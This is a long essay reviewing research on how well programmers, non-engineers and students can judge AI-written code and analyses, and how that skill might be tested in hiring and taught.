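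The protocol also includes a fault-finding test that uses both faulty and correct code and is scored with d′. In a third test, students rework a program without AI, for example a day after building it with AI, and their speed on the two occasions is compared. Aiersilan recommends recruiting 100 people per group and following them for a semester. The experiment is only proposed, so there are no results to compare with performance at work.

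Aiersilan cites a study by Rojas-Galeano (2025) in which 20 undergraduates programmed with AI and then tried to extend the work without it. Many struggled, though they had reported moderate to high confidence. Extending a program is closer to a programmer's daily work than answering questions about it, but the study took place in a classroom.

Asking programmers to explain code is a useful check on whether they have read and understood it, but their explanations are weak evidence that they can judge it. A programmer could correctly explain every line of the cancellation function without noticing that it lacks an ownership check. Asking "What happens if Ben sends Anna's booking number?" would test whether she can follow the data, but would also give away the fault. Only a test that lets programmers overlook the fault can show whether they would have found it themselves.

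### What employers look for

Few employers in one survey tested for any of this. *Don't Be Afraid, Just Learn* (Otten, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 software practitioners in late 2025 and interviewed 11 of them. Of the 41 who had been involved in hiring, 18 said their organization didn't assess candidates' AI skills and five said it did so only indirectly, together 56%. Only three said their organization considered AI skills for every technical role.

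Software practitioners say evaluating AI output matters, but fewer mention looking for that skill in candidates. When Otten and colleagues asked which AI skills mattered most in software development, 20 of 51 respondents mentioned prompting and 16 mentioned analyzing the output. Of the 30 who said what they looked for in candidates, 12 mentioned prompting and five mentioned evaluating output critically. Thirteen of the 51 said code review had become more important, second only to software design, which 15 named. The researchers recruited mostly through their own professional networks, and everyone in the survey used AI, so other employers may think differently.

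One interviewee suggested an assignment in which students generate code, then find and correct its problems. An employer could easily use this as a hiring exercise, but if all the code were faulty, candidates would know that there was something to find. A better exercise would mix sound and faulty pull requests and let candidates accept the sound ones. Candidates should also be able to run the code and use whatever tools the job allows, because reviewing code on paper is a different task.

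A one-hour exercise might have six or eight pull requests. That is far too few to rank similar candidates by d′, though it could reveal someone who accepts everything. Discussing the reasons for each verdict with the candidate would add a good deal of information.

Otten and colleagues asked what employers wanted, but not how the people they hired later performed. To find out whether a reviewing exercise predicts performance, an employer would have to record every candidate's score and later count the faults each new reviewer missed. It would also need to hire some people with low scores, because scores among top scorers alone would vary too little to show a relationship. Real misses may take months to discover. With its staff's agreement, the employer could get an earlier answer by seeding faults in some of the changes they review and removing any they miss before the changes go live.

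## Whether people who are not engineers can do it

The tennis club's secretary can't read code, so she would do badly on a test made of pull requests. But she knows things about the booking page that its programmers may not, such as who may book on league nights and what members do when it rains. No single study settles whether that kind of knowledge is enough to judge such a page, partly because "not an engineer" covers very different people, from a marketing manager who has never programmed to a student who has finished one programming course.

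### Marketing professionals and eight data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people who knew the subject but not the method. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional TV company. For each task, Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu corrected any explanation that didn't match the code, so participants were guaranteed an accurate account of the approach, unlike people outside a study.

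The participants had degrees and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Virk and Liu took several steps to make them careful. Every task had a highlighted note warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticizing it, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

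The researchers sorted the flaws by what a person would need to know to spot them. They called a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a bad decision.

| Task | A flaw in the model's answer | What would reveal it | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a model that predicts sales | It gives the error as a number that is hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or general reasoning | Yes |
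| Find the settings that maximize sales | It treats a competitor's online advertising as something the company can adjust | Marketing knowledge | Yes |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tries only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or general reasoning | Yes |
| Find what drives growth over several weeks | It compares sales only with the same week's conditions | Technical knowledge | Yes |
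| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignores holidays | Marketing knowledge | No |

A lack of technical training didn't stop participants from making technical criticisms. They found a wide range of real flaws, of which 72% involved data science, 33% involved marketing, and 41% needed neither kind of expertise, with some flaws in more than one group. The paper reports 79 flaws in total, but the percentages fit a total of 54, so it probably counted some flaws once per group.

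But they didn't find any flaw reliably. Many flaws were noticed by only one participant, and some of the safety-critical ones by nobody. For example, the model looked for the best advertising budget only within the range the company had already tried. Nobody thought of spending more than ever before, although the option is obvious and takes no statistics to think of. Most participants also overlooked the missing holidays. Ten people is a very small sample, though. Even if a quarter of all such professionals would notice a particular flaw, there is a 6% chance that nobody in a group of ten would.

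The comments show some of what went wrong. One marketing associate approved of the general idea of comparing two models but didn't examine the details. A real estate manager wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, which would usually leave it too little to learn from. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

The marketing officer had a point. The explanation gave the model's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, as about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,573, is roughly how far a typical prediction misses, in the same units as the sales. An error that size makes the model nearly useless if a normal week brings in 20,000, but very good if it brings in two million. A manager can easily compare the error with normal sales, but only after someone has told her to take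 the square root.

### The price range that the model didn't test

The pricing flaw was one of the easier ones to notice. The request named a range of prices and the answer covered only one, so a reader just had to compare the answer with the request. Half of the participants noticed the flaw.

Virk and Liu then tried to make flaws easier to see. They recruited 18 more people with similar backgrounds and presented the explanations as separate steps. In half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to the model's choices, such as a different way to measure the error.

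| Form of the explanation | Found the pricing flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps could plausibly help, because the single price no longer sits in the middle of a paragraph. The alternatives may have drawn attention away from it. But if the layout made no difference, gaps this large would still appear about one time in seven. The pricing flaw was also the only one that was much easier to find with the steps, so it may be the flaw where chance favored the steps most.

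Alternatives seemed to help on four of the eight tasks, where people who saw them found the most flaws. But those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, so the researchers suggest that seeing other options made people think harder in general. They treat this as early evidence. Only some participants could tell that an alternative was better than what the model had done, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

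No data scientists judged the same analyses, so the study can't show how much better people with training would have done. Even professional programmers missed half of the faulty assertions in the Kaufman experiment. Every analysis contained a flaw, so there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current model would probably test the whole price range. But people may still struggle, as the participants did, to apply what they know to an unfamiliar method, even after models stop making these particular mistakes.

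### Students who built applications without seeing the code

Thorgeirsson and colleagues studied 100 students who built applications by prompting an AI. All of them had completed an introductory computing course, so the study compares people with different levels of computing knowledge but includes no one without any.

Each student also wrote a short essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert. Essay grades correlated at 0.29 with scores on the applications, compared with 0.39 for the computing test. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so writing accounts for 8% of the variation in application scores and computing for 15%. Together they account for 21%, leaving 79% to other factors, including other abilities, luck and inconsistent grading.

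A correlation of 0.39 is useful for comparing groups but weak for judging an individual. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 63% of the students in the upper half for computing would also be in the upper half for their applications, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The sample is also too small to establish that computing matters more than writing, since the true correlation for writing could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.46.

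Students who reason well might do better at computing, writing and building applications alike, so the researchers gave everyone a 12-minute reasoning test and adjusted the correlations for its scores. The correlation for computing fell to 0.28, still too large to attribute to chance. The one for writing fell to 0.19, which could be chance (p = 0.066). The reasoning test wasn't very consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.63), so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of reasoning, and some of the remaining 0.28 may also be due to it.

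These results don't show that a computing course would make someone better at the task, because the researchers didn't teach the students anything. Students who enjoy making software may study computing harder and also take more care over an application. In the same study, students who used language models more frequently tended to do worse on the applications (a correlation of −0.26), but that probably doesn't mean using AI less would make them better at using it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that weaker writers may turn to AI more, and they make no causal claim about computing either.

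The students couldn't see the code, so computing knowledge can't have helped by letting them read it. It may have helped them break an application into parts or name what they wanted. Prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between writing and success, and prompting is a separate skill from judging the result.

### What people say they check

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting. A third were non-developers, with no formal training or professional experience in programming, a third were novices and a third were professionals. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the median answers:

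| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could not have built this software otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

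The groups didn't differ significantly on whether the code is fragile, or on any other question about its quality, but they did differ on what they do when it fails. Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception–action gap", meaning that people with little experience know the code may be wrong but can't do much about it. The marketing professionals fit this description. Virk and Liu had warned them on every page about mistakes, but the warnings didn't identify where the mistakes were.

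The two groups may share these perceptions without understanding the problems equally well. The statements were general, so a non-developer could agree that AI code hides deeper problems after reading that somewhere, without being able to name one. With 54 people in each group, the survey may also have been too small to detect slight differences in opinion.

About 45% of the professionals said they always check code before using it, and the only people who said "never" were non-developers. Yet all three groups gave much the same answer about running code unchecked. One reason may be that professionals take "checking" to mean reading the code, while non-developers take it to mean clicking a few buttons. These are all self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Group membership is also a little uncertain. The researchers could match 96 people's answers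 with an earlier questionnaire, and 25 of those people had put themselves in a different group four weeks before.

The researchers also accounted for how long people had used AI for coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how much they programmed without it. With these included, the group someone belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked, but how much they programmed without AI still did. Professional experience is still relevant, since much of it consists of ordinary programming.

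### What people do when someone is watching

For *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students for an hour each, nine from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. The students used Replit, a platform that builds web applications from prompts, to make a budget planner for setting limits and recording spending.

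The students tested their applications often but rarely tried unusual input, such as a negative amount or an empty field. Geng and colleagues counted 1,067 tests of normal use and only 26 of unusual input. Nobody wrote an automated test. Programming experience didn't clearly affect whether students tried unusual input, which six of the ten advanced students and four of the nine beginners did at least once. Many students spent the hour getting basic features to work, so they had little reason to test rare cases.

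The groups differed more in how they described a fault. On average, 29% of a beginner's prompts were vague, such as "it's still not working", compared with 8% of an advanced student's. Seven advanced students referred to specific code in their prompts, but only one beginner did. People can notice without training that a button does nothing, but they need some to tell the agent anything useful about it. The study didn't measure how many faults the students missed.

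People with more programming experience also check code informally. Scientists often write code without being software engineers, and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected their accounts of using AI for it. In 53% of the accounts, the scientist described running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person, and these habits varied little with programming experience. Running the code may be enough to catch an error that makes a chart look obviously wrong. But a mistake in a statistical formula can produce a believable number, and even someone who knows the science may not spot it.

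### A teacher's application for school trips

The most encouraging evidence is a single case. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an application for organizing school trips. Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest, doesn't program but is experienced with applications made in Microsoft Access, a database program. She wrote most of a detailed specification in Romanian, with rules such as a class size of 10 to 27 and a ban on joining another class's trip. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist, added four technical requirements. One was that if a record refers to another, as when a trip names a class, the other record must exist.

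Google AI Studio built the application in about seven minutes. The application was in good Romanian, came with believable sample data and offered only pupils from the right class when a user added someone to a trip. Testing it took more than 24 working hours, with the specialist examining the database and its queries and the teacher trying out the functions. The specialist also built his own version for comparison in about four hours. Some of the testing time presumably went into recording faults for the paper, but checking the generated application still took far longer than the specialist needed to write his own.

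They found many faults in the application. The calendar blocked birth dates that were too early, but users could still type them in. Changing a pupil's birth date didn't update the pupil's age. The headings in one list of totals were one column too far left. The application also accepted two identical trips, and a monastery visit in the year 1 for a class from 2025.

A teacher can see that all of these are wrong without knowing anything about databases. But she has to think of typing in a date that the calendar refuses, or entering the same trip twice, as a good tester does out of habit. The specialist could find the duplicate trips more systematically because he knew that every main table in a database needs a rule that tells its records apart. That rule had been left out of the specification on purpose to see whether the AI would add it.

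Mancas and Mancas conclude that almost anybody can build software this way, but their case shows that one enthusiastic teacher could, with an expert who improved the specification and did part of the testing. They are also generous in listing the enforcement of all requested rules among the application's strengths, since hand-typed birth dates broke two of them. They published the application on the web and don't report checking who could open its records. The pupils were invented, but a school that entered real children's names and birth dates would need to know who could see them.

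### Recent evidence on newer tools

*FlowCheck* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that better models will leave so few faults that a non-engineer's limits hardly matter. The paper presents a tool to help non-engineers check their applications. The researchers had two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3, and the commercial platform Lovable each build four small applications, including an image gallery and a shop with discount codes. They wrote down what each application should do before generating it, then checked it by hand after the first version and after each of three changes. They found 23 different failures in these 48 versions, with at least one from every system and in every application.

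That study tested the tools, not people's ability to notice the failures. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which did test people, novices and experts who worked with coding agents submitted equally accurate code, but the novices understood theirs less well. An employer or teacher who sees only the finished program therefore can't tell who could judge the next one. However, this result is about understanding code, which is a different skill from finding faults in it.

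Some professions are already advising their members on coding with AI. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) offers a framework for doctors and other clinicians without technical training. It draws on its authors' experience as early users and doesn't include a trial, so it can't show how many faults a clinician who followed it would catch.

### Which judgments need which knowledge

Together, these studies suggest that the work can be divided by the knowledge it needs. For the club's booking page, the division might look like this:

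| Question | Knowledge needed | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the cancellation rules the ones the club wants? | How the club works | The secretary |
| Does the page refuse an overlapping booking? | The right answer for one example | The secretary once, then a test after every change |
| What happens with a date in the past or an empty name? | The habit of trying odd input | The secretary, with a list of things to try |
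| Can Ben open Anna's booking? | That a browser can request any address | The secretary once someone has explained it, then a test |
| Can two members book the same court at the same moment? | How programs handle simultaneous requests | A specialist, who can also write a test |
| Does the page store passwords safely? | Security | A specialist |
| Can another programmer maintain the code? | Programming | A specialist |

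Domain knowledge is enough to decide what a program should do and whether a particular result is right. It is less useful for judging a description of a method, as when the marketing professionals overlooked the holidays. Several asked for charts and concrete figures. A manager who sees predicted sales plotted against last December's will probably notice a missing Christmas peak sooner than one who reads about a "Random Forest Regressor". Programmers also chose between candidate programs more accurately after judging specific examples.

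Many of the technical checks, like the one with Anna's and Ben's accounts, are easy to carry out but hard to think of. To think of that one, the secretary would need to learn one fact about browsers, which takes far less time than learning to program.

An agent can write tests for anything with a known answer, but the secretary still has to supply the answers, because an agent that got the cancellation rule wrong may well repeat the mistake in its test.

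Asking colleagues is a cheap alternative to a specialist, but it works only for flaws that a fair number of people would notice. If half of them would spot a flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three people working separately will find it. If only one in 20 would, the chance is 14%. If nobody at the club has heard of a technical fault, the whole committee will miss it.

The secretary therefore has to know when to call a specialist, and she can often tell without seeing any code. She knows whether the program holds other people's details, takes payments, or does anything that can't be undone. Most non-developers may seldom need a specialist, since a fault in something like a quiz for a family party harms nobody. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 65% of non-developers used AI coding for hobbies or creative projects and only 17% for software they use in production at work.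 The case for a specialist is much stronger when strangers will use the program, because many live applications in the Deng audit had serious security faults.

Nobody has tested this division of work as a whole, and training might change it. A search of 2026 preprints found no study that taught non-engineers to judge AI-written software or analyses and then tested them on new examples. Virk and Liu treated their participants' ability as fixed and left training to later research, and Fawzy and colleagues call for studies of whether teaching helps.

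## Teaching the skill

Most exercises proposed for teaching people to judge AI output adapt older ones. The theories behind them come largely from research on how students learn mathematics and programming. Far fewer studies have tested whether the exercises make anyone better at finding faults.

### How teachers train judgment

One exercise is to compare a faulty example with a correct one. Students might see two versions of the tennis club's cancellation function and have to explain the only difference, which is that one checks who owns the booking and the other doesn't. Either version looks complete on its own. In theory, the contrast draws attention to the feature that matters and away from superficial ones such as variable names. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) cites experiments in which studying incorrect examples, usually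 beside correct ones, improved students' understanding of decimals and algebra. The incorrect examples helped most when students had to explain what was wrong.

Explaining code in plain words, which learning researchers call self-explanation, can also help, depending on what the teacher asks. A learner who paraphrases each line ("it looks up the booking, then deletes it") may never notice what the lines do together. If the teacher asks what the function relies on, the learner might answer that members will send only their own booking numbers, an assumption most people would want to check. In research that Dickey and colleagues cite, students who explained a worked solution in terms of its principles were better able to apply what they learned to new problems.

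In debugging practice, the learner starts with a program that fails, proposes a cause, predicts what she would see if that were the cause, and checks. Suppose 18:00 bookings vanish from the club's calendar. She might guess that the page drops the first booking of the evening, and predict that adding one at 17:00 will bring the 18:00 booking back. Beginners often skip the guess and change lines until something works, according to research cited in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026). The same research suggests that people who learn to write code don't automatically learn to debug it. The theory behind such exercises is that people learn more from tasks hard enough to make them think, but not so hard that they flounder.

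Writing tests first makes a learner decide what the correct result is before she sees the program's. If the two differ, either the program is wrong or she has misunderstood the task, and she learns something in both cases. But if she never imagines one user trying to cancel another's booking, she won't write a test for it. Teachers can start by supplying a list of problematic users and inputs, then take it away later.

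In peer review, a rubric gives beginners a similar list of criteria for judging work. For the booking page, the rubric might cover who is allowed to call each function and what happens if the function stops halfway. Dickey and colleagues describe a systematic review of peer code review in universities, which found that students saw alternative solutions and paid more attention to quality. It also found that beginners often lacked the expertise to review well without a rubric and other support. Other research they cite suggests that combining several students' reviews makes the result more accurate.

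In a design studio, students pin up unfinished work, critique it against the brief with a teacher and one another, then revise it and show it again. This is a form of apprenticeship in which beginners hear how an experienced designer traces a vague feeling about a poster to its cause. A teacher's preference doesn't settle which design is better, since two professional designers choose the same app screen only about 62% of the time. Teachers' judgments are more reliable when the class discusses whether people can read the date from across the street.

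### Correct programs with one fault added

AI models now solve most beginner programming tasks correctly, which gives students little reason to read the code. Pădurean and colleagues tried to give them a reason by adding errors to the correct code. In the second half of 2025, 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland wrote prompts for up to five small programs. The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each one student's attempt at one task.

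GPT-4o-mini wrote a program from each prompt, and the platform ran it against a set of hidden tests. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the platform sent it back to the same model with instructions to add a realistic fault. The model produced five versions, and the student received the first one that ran but failed the tests. If none qualified, the student received the correct program, which happened about 7% of the time. The researchers had warned the students that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the screen didn't show which faults were deliberate.

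In one session, a student had to sort part of a list of numbers, from position `start` to position `end`. The student first asked the model to reverse the numbers and got a program that did so. After the student corrected the request, the model wrote a correct sorting program, and the platform broke it. One common way to write the correct program is:

```
for (int i = start; i <= end; i++)
    for (int j = i + 1; j <= end; j++)
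        if (array[i] > array[j])
            swap(&array[i], &array[j]);
```

The outer loop takes each position in turn. The inner loop compares it with every later position and swaps the two numbers if the later one is smaller. The platform's fault was to start the inner loop at `start` instead of `i + 1`, so it also revisits earlier positions and undoes the sorting. The code above then always sorts from largest to smallest, turning 3, 1, 2 into 3, 2, 1.

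A student who sees the numbers in reverse order may well change `>` to `<`. The wrong starting point and the reversed comparison happen to produce a correct sort together, so she would pass the tests without having found the fault or understood why her repair worked. To find out whether students found the fault, a teacher therefore has to ask them to explain it.

Students responded differently to the two kinds of fault. These figures are for the first program in a session, when it was faulty:

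| Student's response | Model's own fault | Injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 45% | 68% |
| Wrote a new prompt | 52% | 31% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |
| Share of editors who got the program working | 63% | 92% |

A program with an injected fault is usually one small change away from working. When the fault is the model's own, the program is often based on a wrong interpretation of the request, and students tended to reply by adding details they had left out, such as the function's exact name and inputs. This doesn't show that injected faults are easier for any given student, because students received one only after writing a prompt good enough to produce a correct program. On the hardest task, binary addition, 93% of the model's first replies contained a fault that had not been injected.

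Pădurean and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 90% after injected faults and 51% after the model's own faults. But when a student wrote a new prompt, the researchers counted a success if the model's next program was correct before the platform injected a fault into it. Many of the students counted as successful this way were looking at another faulty program. The 92% success rate for students who edited the code is a better measure of repair.

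The exercise gave students practice in repairing faults but much less in detecting them. The hidden tests showed them that a program had failed, and nearly every program failed. A reviewer at work has to decide whether there is a fault, usually after the code has passed every test.

The researchers didn't test whether the students reviewed code better afterwards, and they had no comparison class. The students thought the exercise was useful. In a sample of 204 comments, they mostly named understanding code and debugging as the benefits, and one student compared the exercise to training for chess with puzzles. Pădurean and colleagues recommend testing students before and after such exercises and comparing groups with and without injected faults.

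### Solving problems or grading an AI system's answers

Dickey and colleagues did have a comparison group in their study of 220 students in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University in spring 2025. Each of the six homework assignments had four exercises, and the first three were the same for everyone. For the fourth and hardest, half of the class solved a problem. The other half gave the same problem to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and graded its answer, saying whether any error was minor or fatal and explaining why. The groups swapped roles after the midterm exam. The researchers gave students who usually studied together the same task.

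In one exercise, students had to build the longest possible amusement-park ride from spare parts that climb and drop, without going below ground. A part that starts with a steep drop can be used only when the ride is already high enough, so a good algorithm first sorts the parts by how far they drop. ChatGPT left out this step. It also often used a one-dimensional table where the problem needs two dimensions, one for the parts and one for the height of the ride.

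On the midterm, students who had graded AI answers averaged 60.7 out of 101, and those who had solved the problems averaged 61.8. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points in favor of solving to 3 in favor of grading. Final exam scores were also close, at 58.2 and 59.1 out of 113, but they are weaker evidence because by then both groups had done each activity for half of the course.

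Each exam also had one question that needed the same idea as a fourth, earlier exercise. The midterm question was so hard that at least half of each group scored zero. On the final, students who had graded an AI answer to the earlier exercise averaged 5.4 out of 15, and those who had solved it averaged 5.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Teachers can probably replace a few hard problems with grading exercises without hurting exam results much, but the study tested only a small change. The fourth exercise was worth 10 of the 100 points on each assignment, and each student graded only three AI answers during the course. Dickey and colleagues also warn that finding no significant difference doesn't prove the two activities are equally good.

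The exams measured how well students had learned algorithms, not how well they could judge a solution, so students who graded AI answers could have become much better at judging without raising their exam scores. The homework would also have been poor training in deciding whether an answer contains an error. The researchers had deliberately chosen problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong, so a student who always assumed there was an error would nearly always have been right.

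Students didn't find grading especially helpful. Their median rating was neutral, and 77% said the exercises hadn't changed how they studied. Dickey and colleagues suggest that, besides giving a diagnosis, students could find the first invalid step, construct an input that makes the algorithm fail, and propose a correction.

### Does judging code depend on writing it?

If people learn to judge code by writing it, coding agents create a problem for the next generation of reviewers. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how a developer used to learn by searching for answers, reading explanations, weighing alternatives and writing a fix she could justify. An agent lets her skip all of these steps. A commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) calls this a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes experience that people used to gain by working without it.

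*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a randomized trial carried out through a fellowship program at Anthropic. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with it. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the whole solution on request. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering concepts, code reading and debugging.

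Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Because the study had so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to seven quiz points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference may be due to chance.

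The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but people without AI had run into more errors, a median of three compared with one. In Trio, for example, an instruction to pause needs the word `await` in front of it. Without it, the program doesn't pause, and Python prints a warning. Someone who has puzzled over that warning will probably look for a missing `await` in other people's code. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by solving such errors unaided, though they didn't test this separately.

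They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
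| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The five people in the last two rows let the assistant write code and still averaged about 75% on the quiz, more than the group without AI. People who retyped the assistant's code did no better than those who pasted it. Both findings suggest that thinking about the code matters more than typing it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been stronger programmers. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) reports a similar split in earlier research, with some beginners using generated code to understand a problem and others coming to depend on it.

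People in the trial had a chat assistant for at most 35 minutes and took the quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do. *(Im)Paired Programming* tested an agent, though it measured how well people understood their own code rather than how much they had learned. The 54 students built a game like noughts and crosses as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their files, while the others had a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

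The agent users did much worse on 12 questions about their code than the people who had written their code themselves. Agent users who approved changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the other group's average, and those who let changes through automatically averaged 62%.

Half of the questions tested whether students could recognize pieces of their own program, which favors people who typed it. The agent users did worse on three of the four kinds of question. They did not do worse at predicting how the page would behave if a piece of code changed, which is probably the closest of the four to what a reviewer does.

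There are also reasons to teach reading first. A learner can follow a program long before she can write it, and a teacher can show her many faults that she wouldn't make herself. One of the Auckland students gave this as a benefit of the exercise. Practice at writing also doesn't guarantee good judgment, since neither programming experience nor practice at writing assertions predicted accuracy in the Kaufman experiment. The Purdue students who graded solutions did about as well in their exams as those who constructed them.

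The evidence fits a mild version of the claim that judging something takes the knowledge needed to build it. People seem to need some experience of working through problems in the kind of code they will judge, whether by fixing their own errors or by asking why someone else's code works, but they may not need to have written that code themselves. None of these studies made the comparison needed for a better answer, which would involve teaching one class mainly by reading code and another mainly by writing it, then having both judge the same mix of sound and faulty programs.

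### Experienced developers who stop writing

Developers who learned to program before AI risk losing a skill they already have. One with 20 years' experience told Huang and colleagues that there was "no way I'll EVER go back to coding by hand". In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said that with AI they less often break large problems into parts, step through code with a debugger, or review other developers' pull requests. If they are right, some experienced engineers are getting less practice at both reading and writing code.

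Many developers worry that using AI will weaken their skills. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, but notes that their answers don't establish any measurable change in ability. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a warning, building on research into aviation automation, that AI assistants may weaken skills in ways their users can't detect. Developers may therefore be wrong about whether their skills have declined.

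*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) summarizes research that found skills fade more slowly when people have practised them well beyond first mastering them. A developer with 20 years of practice may therefore lose less skill than one who stopped writing code after a year. The Trio trial can't show whether this is true, because it measured how people learn something new. To find out, researchers would have to test how well experienced developers tell sound code changes from faulty ones, then test them again a year later, with only some of them continuing to write code in between.

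### Training with a test before and after

A search found no studies that measured how well people spotted faults in AI-written code before and after training. In *AgentForge* (2026), 37 students practised up to four jobs in a software team, including code reviewer, alongside AI agents. The study compared surveys from before and after the practice, but a survey can't measure how many faults a student would catch.

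The nearest result comes from another field, where intelligence analysts who trained to recognize AI-generated images became better at it, not just more suspicious. This shows that a short course can improve one kind of judgment about AI output. But spotting a fake photograph has little in common with noticing a missing access check, so the size of the gain doesn't predict how much training would help people judge code.

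In their large studies, Peng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured professional designers' judgment but did not train them. A before-and-after test of studio critique would need posters with definite faults, such as a wrong date or text too small to read from the required distance. If students instead chose the better poster, a higher score might only mean that they had learned their teacher's taste.

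### A practice sequence

Suppose the firm that maintains the tennis club's website takes on a trainee who will mostly review what agents write. The evidence supports a sequence like this one, though no study has tested the whole sequence or the order of its steps.

1. She writes small programs without AI, in the language and with the libraries she will review, and fixes her own errors. The Trio trial supports this step, but only with a quiz taken minutes later.
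2. She has an agent write similar programs, asks why each part is there, and explains in her own words what the code relies on. A handful of people in the Trio trial did well this way by choice. It is untested whether it works for people who do it because a teacher told them to.
3. She compares faulty and correct versions of the same function and says what difference the fault makes. This helped students with algebra and decimals. Its effect on judging programs is untested.
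4. She repairs AI-written programs that contain one fault, with a failing test to guide her, and explains her repair. The Auckland students could do the repairs, and most of those who commented found the practice useful. Any effect on later reviewing is untested.
5. She judges a mixture of sound and faulty changes that all pass their tests. Before opening each one she writes down what it should do, and afterwards she gives a verdict, a reason and her confidence, then sees the answer. This is the closest exercise to the job, and it is untested as training for code.
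6. She reviews real changes with a rubric, separately from a colleague, and the two compare what they found. Research on peer review among students supports this. It is untested for code written by agents.

The fifth step needs the same mix as the firm's reviewing test, including faults that agents made on their own. Practicing only on injected faults would be too narrow, because those in Auckland were mostly small slips that could be fixed by changing a few characters.

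A design trainee could follow much the same steps with posters or brackets. She would make a few herself, compare a flawed one with a sound one, and then judge a mixed set against a written brief. She would also need to practise rejecting every option, because a generator will always produce something to choose from.
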